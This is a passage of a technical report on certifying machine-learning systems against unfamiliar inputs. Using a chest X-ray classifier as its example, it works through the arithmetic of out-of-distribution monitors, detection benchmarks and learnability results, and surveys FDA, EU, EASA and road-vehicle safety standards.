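
Using both types of check catches more inputs, but some can pass both. For example, a child's image and record can pass even if the recorded age is wrong, because the record looks right and the image looks familiar.

### What a monitor does to the error rate

In the earlier exposure calculation, 5% of images were untested, and the classifier misread 30% of those and 2% of the rest, for a total error rate of 3.4%. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the untested images and wrongly rejects 5% of the ordinary ones, regardless of whether the classifier would have read them correctly.

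Of 10,000 images, 500 are of untested kinds. The monitor rejects 400 of these, and the classifier makes 30 errors on the other 100. The monitor also rejects 475 of the 9,500 ordinary images, and the classifier makes about 180 errors on the remaining 9,025. The product therefore gives wrong answers on about 210 images, or 2.1% of the total, and sends 875, or about 8.8%, to a clinician.

In general, with the untested share u and the error rates a and b as before, let d be the share of untested images the monitor catches and f the share of ordinary images it wrongly rejects. Then

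errors issued = (1 − u)(1 − f) · a + u(1 − d) · b,

images handed over = (1 − u) · f + u · d.

| Untested images caught | Errors issued, as a share of all images | Errors issued, as a share of answers | Images handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 3.4% | 3.4% | None |
| 40% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

When the monitor detects 40% of unfamiliar images instead of 80%, it prevents only about half as many errors, but clinicians still receive more than three-quarters as many images. At 40%, most of those images are the 475 ordinary ones that the monitor rejects regardless of its detection rate.

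The certificate also has to state whether it limits errors as a share of all images or as a share of answers. A product can reduce its errors as a share of all images by answering less often, even if its answers are no more accurate. If the limit is 2% of answers, a product whose monitor catches every untested image only just meets it.

The calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch an image whether the classifier reads it correctly or not. If the classifier misreads all 100 untested images that the monitor misses, the rate of issued errors rises from 2.1% to 2.8%. This could happen with a monitor based on confidence, because it lets through the answers to which the network assigns the highest confidence.

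### Detection rates come from chosen examples

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets. The familiar images came from tissue samples, gallbladder operations and brain scans. The hardest unfamiliar images, called near-OOD, resembled these but showed, for example, a different cancer, operation or brain disease. For each method, the paper reports the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the method rejects 5% of the familiar ones. The X-ray example has the same 5% false-rejection rate, so the table also shows what each method's average detection rate would mean there.

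| Method | What it uses | Near-OOD images caught | Errors issued in the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Mahalanobis distance at several stages of the network | 88% | 2.0% |
| ViM | Features and outputs | 51% | 2.5% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training examples | 37% | 2.7% |
| MSP | Confidence | 8% | 3.2% |

Rejecting 5% of all images at random would also give an error rate of 3.2%, so confidence was almost useless as a monitor in this test. In the surgical images, when the network answered "grasping tool", its average confidence was 79% for familiar pictures and 94% for pictures of robotic surgery on pigs.

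MDSEns had the best result, but it sets its weights using examples of unfamiliar images, and Gutbrod and colleagues call its scores potentially misleading. It separated images almost perfectly when the scanner, laboratory and species had all changed, but did much worse when the scanner was the same and only the cell type differed. This is encouraging for the scanner update, but less so for a rare implant on a familiar scanner. Methods that did well on ordinary photographs often did poorly on medical images, so a manufacturer can't choose a monitor by its ranking on photographs.

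Some unfamiliar images are much easier to catch. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) reports 97.5% accuracy in detecting chest X-rays taken from the side among frontal ones. A manufacturer could obtain a high detection rate by filling its test with images like these. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of side views and X-rays of feet but only 20% of images with subtle scanner changes. It would catch 91% of the unfamiliar images in a test where 90% of them are the easy kind, but only 28% in use if 90% of them are the subtle kind.

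The proportion of unfamiliar images in a test also affects how trustworthy its rejections look. For lung scans, *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) used 140 unfamiliar and 140 familiar cases. Unfamiliar cases are rarer in use, so a rejected case would be less likely to be unfamiliar there than in the test. The even split doesn't distort the detection rate or the false-rejection rate.

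*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports that, on a test with unfamiliar pathology slides assembled by the researchers, its monitor caught 91.9% of the unfamiliar slides when 90% of the slides it rejected were unfamiliar. If half the slides in that test were unfamiliar, only about 32% of the same monitor's rejections would be correct in a laboratory where 5% of slides were unfamiliar.

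To measure the detection rate in use, the manufacturer would need a random sample of the unfamiliar images that hospitals will submit. It could also test the classifier on that sample. Testing the monitor takes less work, because someone only has to establish that an image is of an untested kind, not diagnose the patient. But neither test is possible for a scanner update that nobody has written yet.

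### Learning to detect what the training data lack

Researchers have also asked whether any method could learn from familiar inputs alone to detect unfamiliar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls detection learnable if a single algorithm converges to the best achievable detector as its training data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

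Let R_in be the share of familiar images that a detector h wrongly rejects, R_out the share of unfamiliar images it accepts, and α the share of all images that are unfamiliar. Leaving aside the diagnosis, its total error rate is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h).

Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires the following condition, where min is the lowest value that any available detector can reach:

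min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out.

The right-hand side is zero because a detector that accepts everything has an R_in of zero and one that rejects everything has an R_out of zero. The condition therefore holds only if a single detector can be perfect at both tasks, which is impossible when the two distributions overlap. Suppose an identical blur appears in 1% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Rejecting blurred images reduces total errors only if more than about 2% of all images are unfamiliar, and the training data contain no information about that share.

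Learning can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, because many boundaries can fit a finite set of familiar images. Fang and colleagues find that detection can be learned in some cases, including when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. For standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays meet this condition, but there are so many possible X-rays that the theorem gives no practical guarantee. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single method to work everywhere.

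Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of training examples needed depend on the unknown distributions, so no single number has to be enough for all of them. It is still not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can learn by accepting only inputs within τ of a training example. With more training data, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar inputs.

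This result is less useful to a certifier than to a theorist. The manufacturer would have to show that unfamiliar X-rays are at least τ away, which is another claim about images it has never seen. Unless the size of the familiar region also has a known limit, the manufacturer can't calculate in advance how many images are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the benchmarks have convenient properties, so success on a benchmark may not carry over to data that lacks those properties.

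### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject some that the classifier classifies correctly and accept some that it misclassifies. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested software that outlines organs and tumours, and found good outlines on some scans from changed conditions and several failures on familiar scans.

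Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used two chest X-ray networks to show that a monitor can detect changes that don't affect a network's output. The last stage of each network combines 1,024 features into disease scores, and many changes to the features cancel out in that step. They made six such changes, which left the scores the same. A monitor on the features raised an alarm every time, while one on the scores for five diseases never did.

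The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the score monitor in 52%. The feature signals predicted the loss of accuracy in the networks' probabilities no better than guessing the average loss from other changes, and shifts in the average probability predicted it best. But a feature signal best predicted the loss in AUC, so the most useful monitor depends on which kind of harm the manufacturer wants to detect. Neither network had met the quality standard the researchers set beforehand, so the results are limited evidence about good products.

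These monitors compare batches of 200 images, so they could reveal a scanner update within days but could not reject an image from one patient with an implant. They are better suited to surveillance after release, which the law may require anyway, than to decisions about individual patients.

A manufacturer could instead build the monitor to detect errors. Confidence did badly at detecting unfamiliar images, but it is hard to beat at this task. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on six types of medical image, and none consistently outperformed it. Methods that were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily find more errors on familiar ones. A similar comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ranked plain confidence best overall.

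Confidence can be the best available score and still not be good enough. Chapagai and colleagues tested two networks at new hospitals, measuring confidence as the distance between a network's score and its alert threshold. This distance separated correct alerts from false ones with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's alerts were false, and keeping only the most confident half lowered this to 42.1%. Adding information from heatmaps never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01.

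Results were more encouraging for a liver-outlining program already in clinical use. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six monitors on scans from 400 patients at their own centre and 100 patients from 69 outside sites. Three readers judged whether each outline needed major editing. The best monitor compared outlines from five copies of the network, trained on different parts of the data, and flagged scans where they disagreed.

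| | Own centre | Outside sites |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines that failed | 13 | 5 |
| Failures caught by the best monitor | 13 | 5 |
| Failures caught by confidence | 7 | 2 |
| Good outlines wrongly flagged by the best monitor | 12% | 23% |

The perfect scores come from few cases. By the zero-failure rule, at 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 79% after catching 13 out of 13 cases, and as low as 55% after catching 5 out of 5. The published intervals run from 100% to 100% because the researchers calculated them by resampling the observed cases, and a resample of 13 caught failures cannot contain a missed one.

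The monitor flagged almost twice the share of good outlines at outside sites, so those hospitals would have more unnecessary work. Bennett and colleagues also needed 52 known failures, from a separate group of 400 patients, to set the monitors' thresholds. They warn that collecting failures by hand is impractical at scale, and that a manufacturer may have to repeat the process whenever the model changes.

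### Handing cases to a clinician

Clinicians must still read the images that the monitor rejects. In the X-ray example with 80% detection, the classifier would have misread about 130 (15%) of the 875 rejected images, so handing them over reduces the total number of misread images only if clinicians misread fewer than 15% of them. The total falls from 3.4% of all images to 2.5% if clinicians misread 5% of the rejected images, but rises to 3.9% if they misread 20%.

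Clinicians are likely to do better on some rejected images than others. A radiologist might read images rejected because of a scanner update as well as any others, but unusual anatomy or a badly positioned patient may be hard for both the radiologist and the software. In Lohn's speech comparison, human transcribers made about as many mistakes as the software on Indian accents, so handing those recordings to people would have gained almost nothing. A manufacturer should measure clinicians' accuracy on rejected cases, since their average accuracy may be misleading.

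Radiologists also have to be available to read the X-rays that the monitor rejects. A hospital network that takes two million X-rays a year would hand over 175,000. At five minutes each, that is about 14,600 hours of reading, enough for roughly nine full-time radiologists. The workload can also rise suddenly. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would normally hand over about 18. If a scanner update makes every image unfamiliar and the monitor catches 80%, that rises to 160 a day. If the product moves urgent cases up the queue, rejected images need a safe default position, or a patient with a collapsed lung could wait longer than without the software.

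If radiologists already read every X-ray, rejecting one adds no reading and only withholds the classifier's prediction. The benefit then depends on how much that prediction would have influenced them. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which clinicians worked with a systematically biased model, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm the model caused. A warning beside a wrong prediction might also fail to offset the harm, so hiding the prediction may be safer.

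The monitor could also make clinicians less alert. The classifier would have been right on 85% of the rejected images, and clinicians who keep finding nothing unusual in them may stop taking rejections seriously. They may also check the accepted images less carefully because the monitor has passed them, although all 210 wrong answers in the example are among the accepted images.

### Lowering exposure enough

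Supporters of monitoring can accept most of these limits and reply that a monitor only has to catch enough untested images for the certified claim to hold. Suppose the certificate allows errors on 3% of all images, and nobody knows how the classifier performs on untested kinds. In the worst case, it misreads every untested image that the monitor misses. With the other figures unchanged, the monitor then has to catch about 76% of untested images. If the manufacturer can show that the classifier misreads no more than 30% of untested images, catching about 20% is enough.

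This is a good argument for using monitors. By the zero-failure rule, catching 11 out of 11 unfamiliar images would be enough to show a catch rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. But the 11 have to be a random sample of the unfamiliar images in use, and the limit on the untested share has to hold. If updated scanners raise that share from 5% to 20%, a monitor that catches 80% of unfamiliar images could let errors reach 5.5% of all images in the worst case. A monitor can therefore replace some evidence about the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but the manufacturer then needs evidence about how common those inputs are and how often the monitor catches them.

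Engineers can make that evidence more relevant by deriving the monitor's task from the system's known weaknesses. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, did this for a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They measured which sensor faults pushed the estimate more than 3 degrees off, then required the monitor to raise an alarm for those faults but not for ones the network tolerated.

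None of their four detectors met the requirement for every fault. All four missed brief signal dropouts, which was acceptable because the network was robust to them. But a constant sensor offset could push the estimate out of tolerance, and even the best detector for that fault was inadequate. Scholz and colleagues recommend adding plausibility checks and backup controllers elsewhere in the system, and a separate unit to keep the vehicle inside its ODD.

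In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from possible accidents. For a car that parks itself, they trace a collision with a pedestrian back to conditions such as fog, poor lighting and a wet road. Each condition becomes an ODD attribute that the car can measure. During operation, the readings go into a Bayesian network, a model of how the conditions affect one another and the outcome. The network estimates the probability that the object detector is working safely and how uncertain that estimate is. The monitor therefore responds to conditions that the engineers have connected to harm, but not to any that the hazard analysis left out.

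They also use simulation results to adjust the limits automatically, and the adjusted limits need review. In their published example, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another rule, with the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it when rainfall is no more than 1.84 centimetres an hour. The two rules therefore contradict each other at, for example, 60 km/h in light rain.

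## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

The X-ray classifier's manufacturer could test across the approved domain, measure robustness and add a monitor, but it will probably submit little more evidence than regulators ask for. Regulators differ on whether a manufacturer has to describe the operating conditions, whether it has to quantify reliability within them, which robustness evidence it has to provide, and what it has to show about inputs outside those conditions.

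The texts also differ in legal force. Manufacturers must follow laws and regulations. Guidance explains how an authority expects to judge compliance, but a manufacturer may comply in another way if it can justify doing so. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Most of the specific advice on learned systems is in guidance, drafts and standards, while the binding rules tend to be general.

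### Binding rules for medical devices in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may enter the US market. A manufacturer usually has to show either that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale or that there is reasonable assurance it is safe and effective.

Some binding rules apply to a single type of device. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the FDA published final orders on November 30 for two types of software, one that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation (a treatment that destroys diseased tissue) and one that analyses images from a swallowed camera. Both are now in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and every product of either type must meet a list of "special controls". For the camera software, these address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.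 The FDA had first applied that classification in December 2023, almost three years before it published the rule.

The FDA's quality rules apply more widely, and for many devices they used to require "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions". In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of these rules with ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management whose requirements it considers substantially similar. A requirement to test under conditions of use does not specify how many X-rays to test or how many errors are acceptable.

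The FDA sets out its detailed expectations in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of non-binding recommendations published in January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version only on the B-list, which covers documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, so the text was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after publication. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software in January 2026, which leaves less older guidance to use in the meantime.

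A manufacturer can't safely ignore the draft. During a review, the FDA may ask for any further information it needs to evaluate the device, and the draft is a good indication of what its reviewers will want to know.

### Describing the conditions and measuring errors

The FDA defines where a device should work by its intended use rather than by an operational design domain (ODD). In the draft, the FDA asks for a description of the users, the setting and the clinical circumstances that lead to use, and for a list of compatible input devices and acquisition protocols (the settings for taking an image). In the labelling, the manufacturer can list either specific devices or a device specification. After the scanner software update, a list of three makes would still include every updated scanner, but a specification that named the software version would exclude them until the manufacturer had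 tested the update.

The FDA also asks for quantitative results, such as sensitivity, false-positive counts and the share of alerts that are correct, all with confidence intervals. It recommends separate results for subgroups defined by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment, because acceptable performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others.

These subgroup results can be very uncertain. In the earlier test of 1,000 X-rays with 12 errors, the upper bound on the overall error rate was 1.9%. If only 30 of the images come from one make of scanner and the system makes no errors on them, the upper bound for that make is 9.5%. Reporting the confidence interval shows how uncertain the result for that make is.

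Under the draft, the manufacturer states its own performance criteria before the study, and the FDA judges whether they are good enough for the intended use. The draft sets no general limit on errors. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* notes that the agency also recommends fixing the statistical analysis, including the subgroups, in advance. Otherwise, a manufacturer could divide the data in many ways and report only the favourable results.

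### Where the test data come from

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data. It suggests that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate, and that the sites should include different kinds of practice, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital.

By the zero-failure rule, after clean results at three randomly chosen hospitals, the share of all hospitals with a serious problem could still be as high as 63%. A manufacturer that chooses hospitals because they differ may find more problems than this calculation suggests, but it can't then treat those hospitals as a random sample.

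Testing at separate sites also helps expose shortcuts. The FDA mentions datasets in which one instrument took all the images of diseased patients, and pictures of skin cancer that include a ruler. But DeGrave and colleagues warned that data from a new hospital may contain the same cue.

The draft also discourages several ways of making a test too easy:

- Manufacturers should process test data only as the device's real inputs will be processed. They therefore shouldn't remove blurred X-rays from the test unless the finished product rejects them too.
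- They should keep test data away from developers and explain any difference between the tested version of the model and the released one.
- When clinicians supply the reference answers, manufacturers should report how much those clinicians disagree with one another.
- If they use foreign data, they should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the US.

The last recommendation would apply to the public X-ray collections from Hanoi. They are useful for testing whether a network performs well on data from other places, but the FDA may want a higher proportion of US data for AI devices than for conventional ones.

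### Robustness and unfamiliar inputs in the FDA draft

The FDA asks manufacturers to justify why their test data provide "a robust external validation". Here, "robust" describes the study, not how the device responds to perturbations. The request does not specify which perturbations to test, such as blur or a change in brightness, or how much performance may drop.

Results broken down by site and equipment provide some evidence of robustness. If a classifier misses 5% of collapsed lungs on one make of scanner and 15% on another, the FDA's reviewers will see the difference. But these results don't show how the classifier handles a type of scanner missing from the test, or a slightly blurred version of an X-ray it classified correctly.

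The draft's advice on risk is its most relevant part for inputs outside the intended use. The FDA recommends identifying hazards in both normal and fault conditions, including hazards from user error. Sending a child's X-ray to the classifier is a foreseeable user error, so the manufacturer should consider the possible harm even though the device is approved only for adults. The manufacturer could add an age check or a warning, and would not necessarily have to measure the classifier's accuracy on children.

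The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe any quality control they apply to input data. This would include a run-time monitor, but the request does not require them to have one. The agency also wants the labelling to list all known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who have a rare presentation of a disease. A manufacturer could disclose a similar gap for the rare implant, but only if it knows that the implant exists.

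The scanner update closely matches what the FDA calls data drift, in which the systems that produce a device's inputs change in ways that "may not be evident to users". The draft recommends planning to monitor performance after release. If safe use depends on a hospital's own checks, the hospital may need tools and instructions for them.

Monitoring can detect such a change, though only after the classifier has made some errors. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10% at a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day. Radiologists check 20 randomly chosen answers each day and raise an alarm if they find six or more errors among the 100 answers checked over five days. In each five-day period, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5% if the error rate is still 2%, and the chance of detecting a rise to 10% is about 94%. At the 10% rate, the classifier will already have given about 100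 wrong answers over those five days.

### Approving future changes in advance

If monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer may want to retrain the classifier, and might ordinarily need a new authorisation to do so. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes how a manufacturer can seek authorisation for such changes in advance. The law firm Knobbe Martens summarises a predetermined change control plan as a description of the changes that a manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

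For example, a plan could allow the X-ray classifier's manufacturer to retrain it for new scanner software and release it if it makes no more than 12 errors on 1,000 fresh images from updated scanners. The plan should also require a test on images from the old scanners, because retraining could worsen performance on them.

A plan of this kind covers changes to the device and does not control when a hospital updates its scanner. It is useful because nobody can collect images from an update that does not exist yet, but the manufacturer can commit to a method of collecting evidence when the images become available. Until then, the classifier may be running on inputs that nobody has tested, so the hospital still needs to detect the update or switch the product off. The manufacturer also has to describe the modification in advance, which limits what a plan can do about unexpected changes.

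### Generative devices with open-ended inputs

A system that answers written medical questions can receive almost any input, while an X-ray classifier accepts only one kind. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy.

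Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the US regulator considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. The regulator is exploring an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The first stage would use benchmarks to test medical knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to generalise. The second would check performance under real or clinically representative conditions, possibly using old patient records, a period in which the device runs without influencing care, or a prospective study.

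The comparison with doctors is imperfect because learned systems are less predictable than people. An examination can sample a small part of medicine because people who can answer its questions can usually handle related ones. Corso and colleagues found that a model's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy under one kind of change better than its accuracy under another kind did. A benchmark would therefore need to sample many kinds of change, and a good average would not rule out a serious gap.

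The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but some patients would encounter failures that further testing might have found. The case for it is stronger when a clinician can notice and correct a wrong answer. The discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how severe the consequences of an error would be.

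### Clinical evaluation in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) is binding and applies to diagnostic software as well as physical equipment. Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) has to assess it before it enters the market.

The manufacturer must state the intended purpose, the patients and the medical conditions concerned. Annex I of the regulation requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", but gives no failure rate. Article 61 requires the manufacturer to use clinical data to confirm safety and performance "under the normal conditions of the intended use", and to specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough. A 2% limit on errors would therefore come from the manufacturer's argument,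 which the notified body could challenge.

A guidance document from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG 2020-1, divides the evidence for software into three parts:

- Valid clinical association means that the output corresponds to a real medical condition. For the X-ray classifier, the manufacturer would show that the signs it reports do indicate a collapsed lung.
- Technical performance means that the software turns its inputs into the intended output accurately and reliably.
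- Clinical performance means that the output is clinically relevant for the intended patients and purpose.

A test on archived X-rays could support the second part and some of the third. If all the images came from a screening programme, the test would be less convincing evidence about performance in a busy emergency department.

The regulation's risk rules cover some inputs outside the intended use. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would probably include a misrouted X-ray of a child. After release, they must also look for systematic misuse and off-label use during clinical follow-up, partly to check that the stated purpose is correct. If hospitals regularly use the classifier on patients lying flat, the manufacturer can't rely only on the word "upright" in its instructions.

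These duties apply to what a manufacturer can foresee or later discover. They do not require a test on every kind of image that differs from the training data. The general requirement of reliability does not specify perturbations or a permitted drop in performance.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is also binding and adds requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must declare the system's accuracy level and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

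On robustness, Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise within the system or in its environment, including through interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can help meet this requirement. But Article 15 does not specify how much blur an X-ray classifier should tolerate or how far its sensitivity may fall on a new scanner. Tamponi and colleagues criticised this gap when they asked what should stay stable, and under which disturbances.

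The cybersecurity part is more specific about deliberate attacks. It mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and inputs designed to make a model fail, but it gives no radius or success rate for such attacks. If a manufacturer proved that no change of up to 0.001 per pixel alters the output, an assessor would still have to decide whether that radius is relevant.

Other articles fill some of the gaps. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. The provider chooses those thresholds, but must do so before seeing the results. Article 10 requires data that reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness, as well as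 risks from foreseeable misuse. An unknown implant would fall outside that duty, while a change in scanner software is easier to foresee.

Manufacturers are waiting for harmonised standards to make these duties more precise. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. They missed their original deadline in 2025, and the European Commission gave the delay as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

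An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, diagnostic devices that need assessment by a notified body belong to the second group. The Medical Device Regulation applies to these devices in the meantime.

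### Aviation guidance and its terms

Aviation authorities set numerical safety targets for whole aircraft systems. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would destroy the aircraft has to be extremely improbable, which under European guidance means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Since testing cannot demonstrate such a rate for software, engineers rely mainly on a strict development process. A large part of that process is tracing requirements to code, and learned components lack this traceability.

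EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed an alternative called learning assurance. Its March 2024 concept paper describes the guidance as a first set of usable objectives but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA can apply it to individual certification projects, so an applicant may have to address it before general rules exist.

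EASA's guidance distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component. This helps with the mismatch that Ryan and McDermid described, because fog, for example, can affect the aircraft and its image recogniser differently. Applicants should define the component's ODD, collect data that are complete and representative for it, and design the system to recognise inputs outside that domain. EASA's approach therefore includes a form of run-time monitoring, whereas the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their input checks if they have any.

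EASA also asks for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, which limit how much worse a model can be on new data than on its training data. A simple textbook bound considers a family of N possible models and n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error E satisfies

E ≤ E_train + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where E_train is the error on the training data. If a network has a million parameters of 32 bits each, N is 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With 100,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound provides no information. Reducing the added term to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

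Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn in *MLEAP Final Report* that engineers can misunderstand them. Some bounds based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better bound could generalise worse. A separate test set gives a more useful bound for a finished model. Both kinds of bound assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the data, so neither automatically applies to inputs outside that distribution.

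EASA commissioned the MLEAP project from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, and the project's conclusions do not necessarily reflect the agency's views. Galibert and colleagues note that EASA uses "robustness" to cover edge cases, corner cases, outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and deliberate attacks, while ISO/IEC standards can use the term differently. A manufacturer that shows its system is robust to sensor noise could therefore satisfy one definition but only part of another.

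One of the project's examples includes both the changes and the target. A speech recogniser that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions should keep its word error rate at 10% regardless of background noise, accent and speed of speech. An assessor could test this requirement directly, but meeting it would not make the transcripts safe to rely on. If errors affected words independently, about 65% of ten-word instructions would contain at least one error.

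A second example is a system that detects damage on aircraft. Its 95% accuracy target is meant to ensure that it finds most of the damage. If damage is rare, a program that never reports any could meet this target, so the requirement needs a separate limit on missed damage.

Galibert and colleagues also tried methods for checking whether a dataset is complete and representative. They identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, but none of the methods could isolate any of them. Most of the methods had been designed for other purposes, and their results needed careful expert analysis. The researchers still found them useful for organising an assessment. An applicant for a certificate can therefore provide good evidence of coverage for the parameters it has listed, but whether the list is complete remains partly a matter of judgement.

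### From aviation guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which builds on the concept paper. The notice proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of complying with them. It is a consultation document, so it does not create binding duties. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

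Industry engineers are writing a companion standard through the European body EUROCAE and SAE International. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical products that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as its target publication date.

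The standard appears to be late. In a report dated June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development. The working group also plans a document of supporting information, with a target date of June 2027. Until regulators recognise a finished standard, an applicant has to agree much of its evidence with the authority project by project. The evidence can then suit the aircraft, but authorities may ask two applicants for different evidence on similar components.

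### Unknown hazards on the road

Road-vehicle standards deal more directly with conditions that nobody has anticipated. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The standard defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings.

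ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Reduce the risk, for example by redesign or a narrower ODD | Search for these scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Not hazardous | Confirm that the system behaves safely | Investigate where this could reveal hazards |

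The manufacturer searches for unknown hazardous scenarios through methods such as analysis, simulation and driving on public roads. When it finds one, the scenario becomes known and the manufacturer can deal with it. The aim is to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria the manufacturer has justified.

"Unknown" does not mean the same as out-of-distribution (OOD). A scenario can be common in the training data without anyone recognising it as hazardous, and engineers can be well aware of an OOD scenario. In the X-ray example, the rare implant is an unknown hazard until somebody discovers that the classifier fails on it. The hazard is then known, even if the training data still contain no examples of the implant.

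Finding no new hazardous scenarios in a test gives limited reassurance. If a test fleet drives a million representative kilometres without encountering one, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about three per million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet that drives a billion kilometres a year would encounter about 3,000 a year. The manufacturer also has to estimate how many of those would lead to an accident, and repeat the search if vehicles or roads change.

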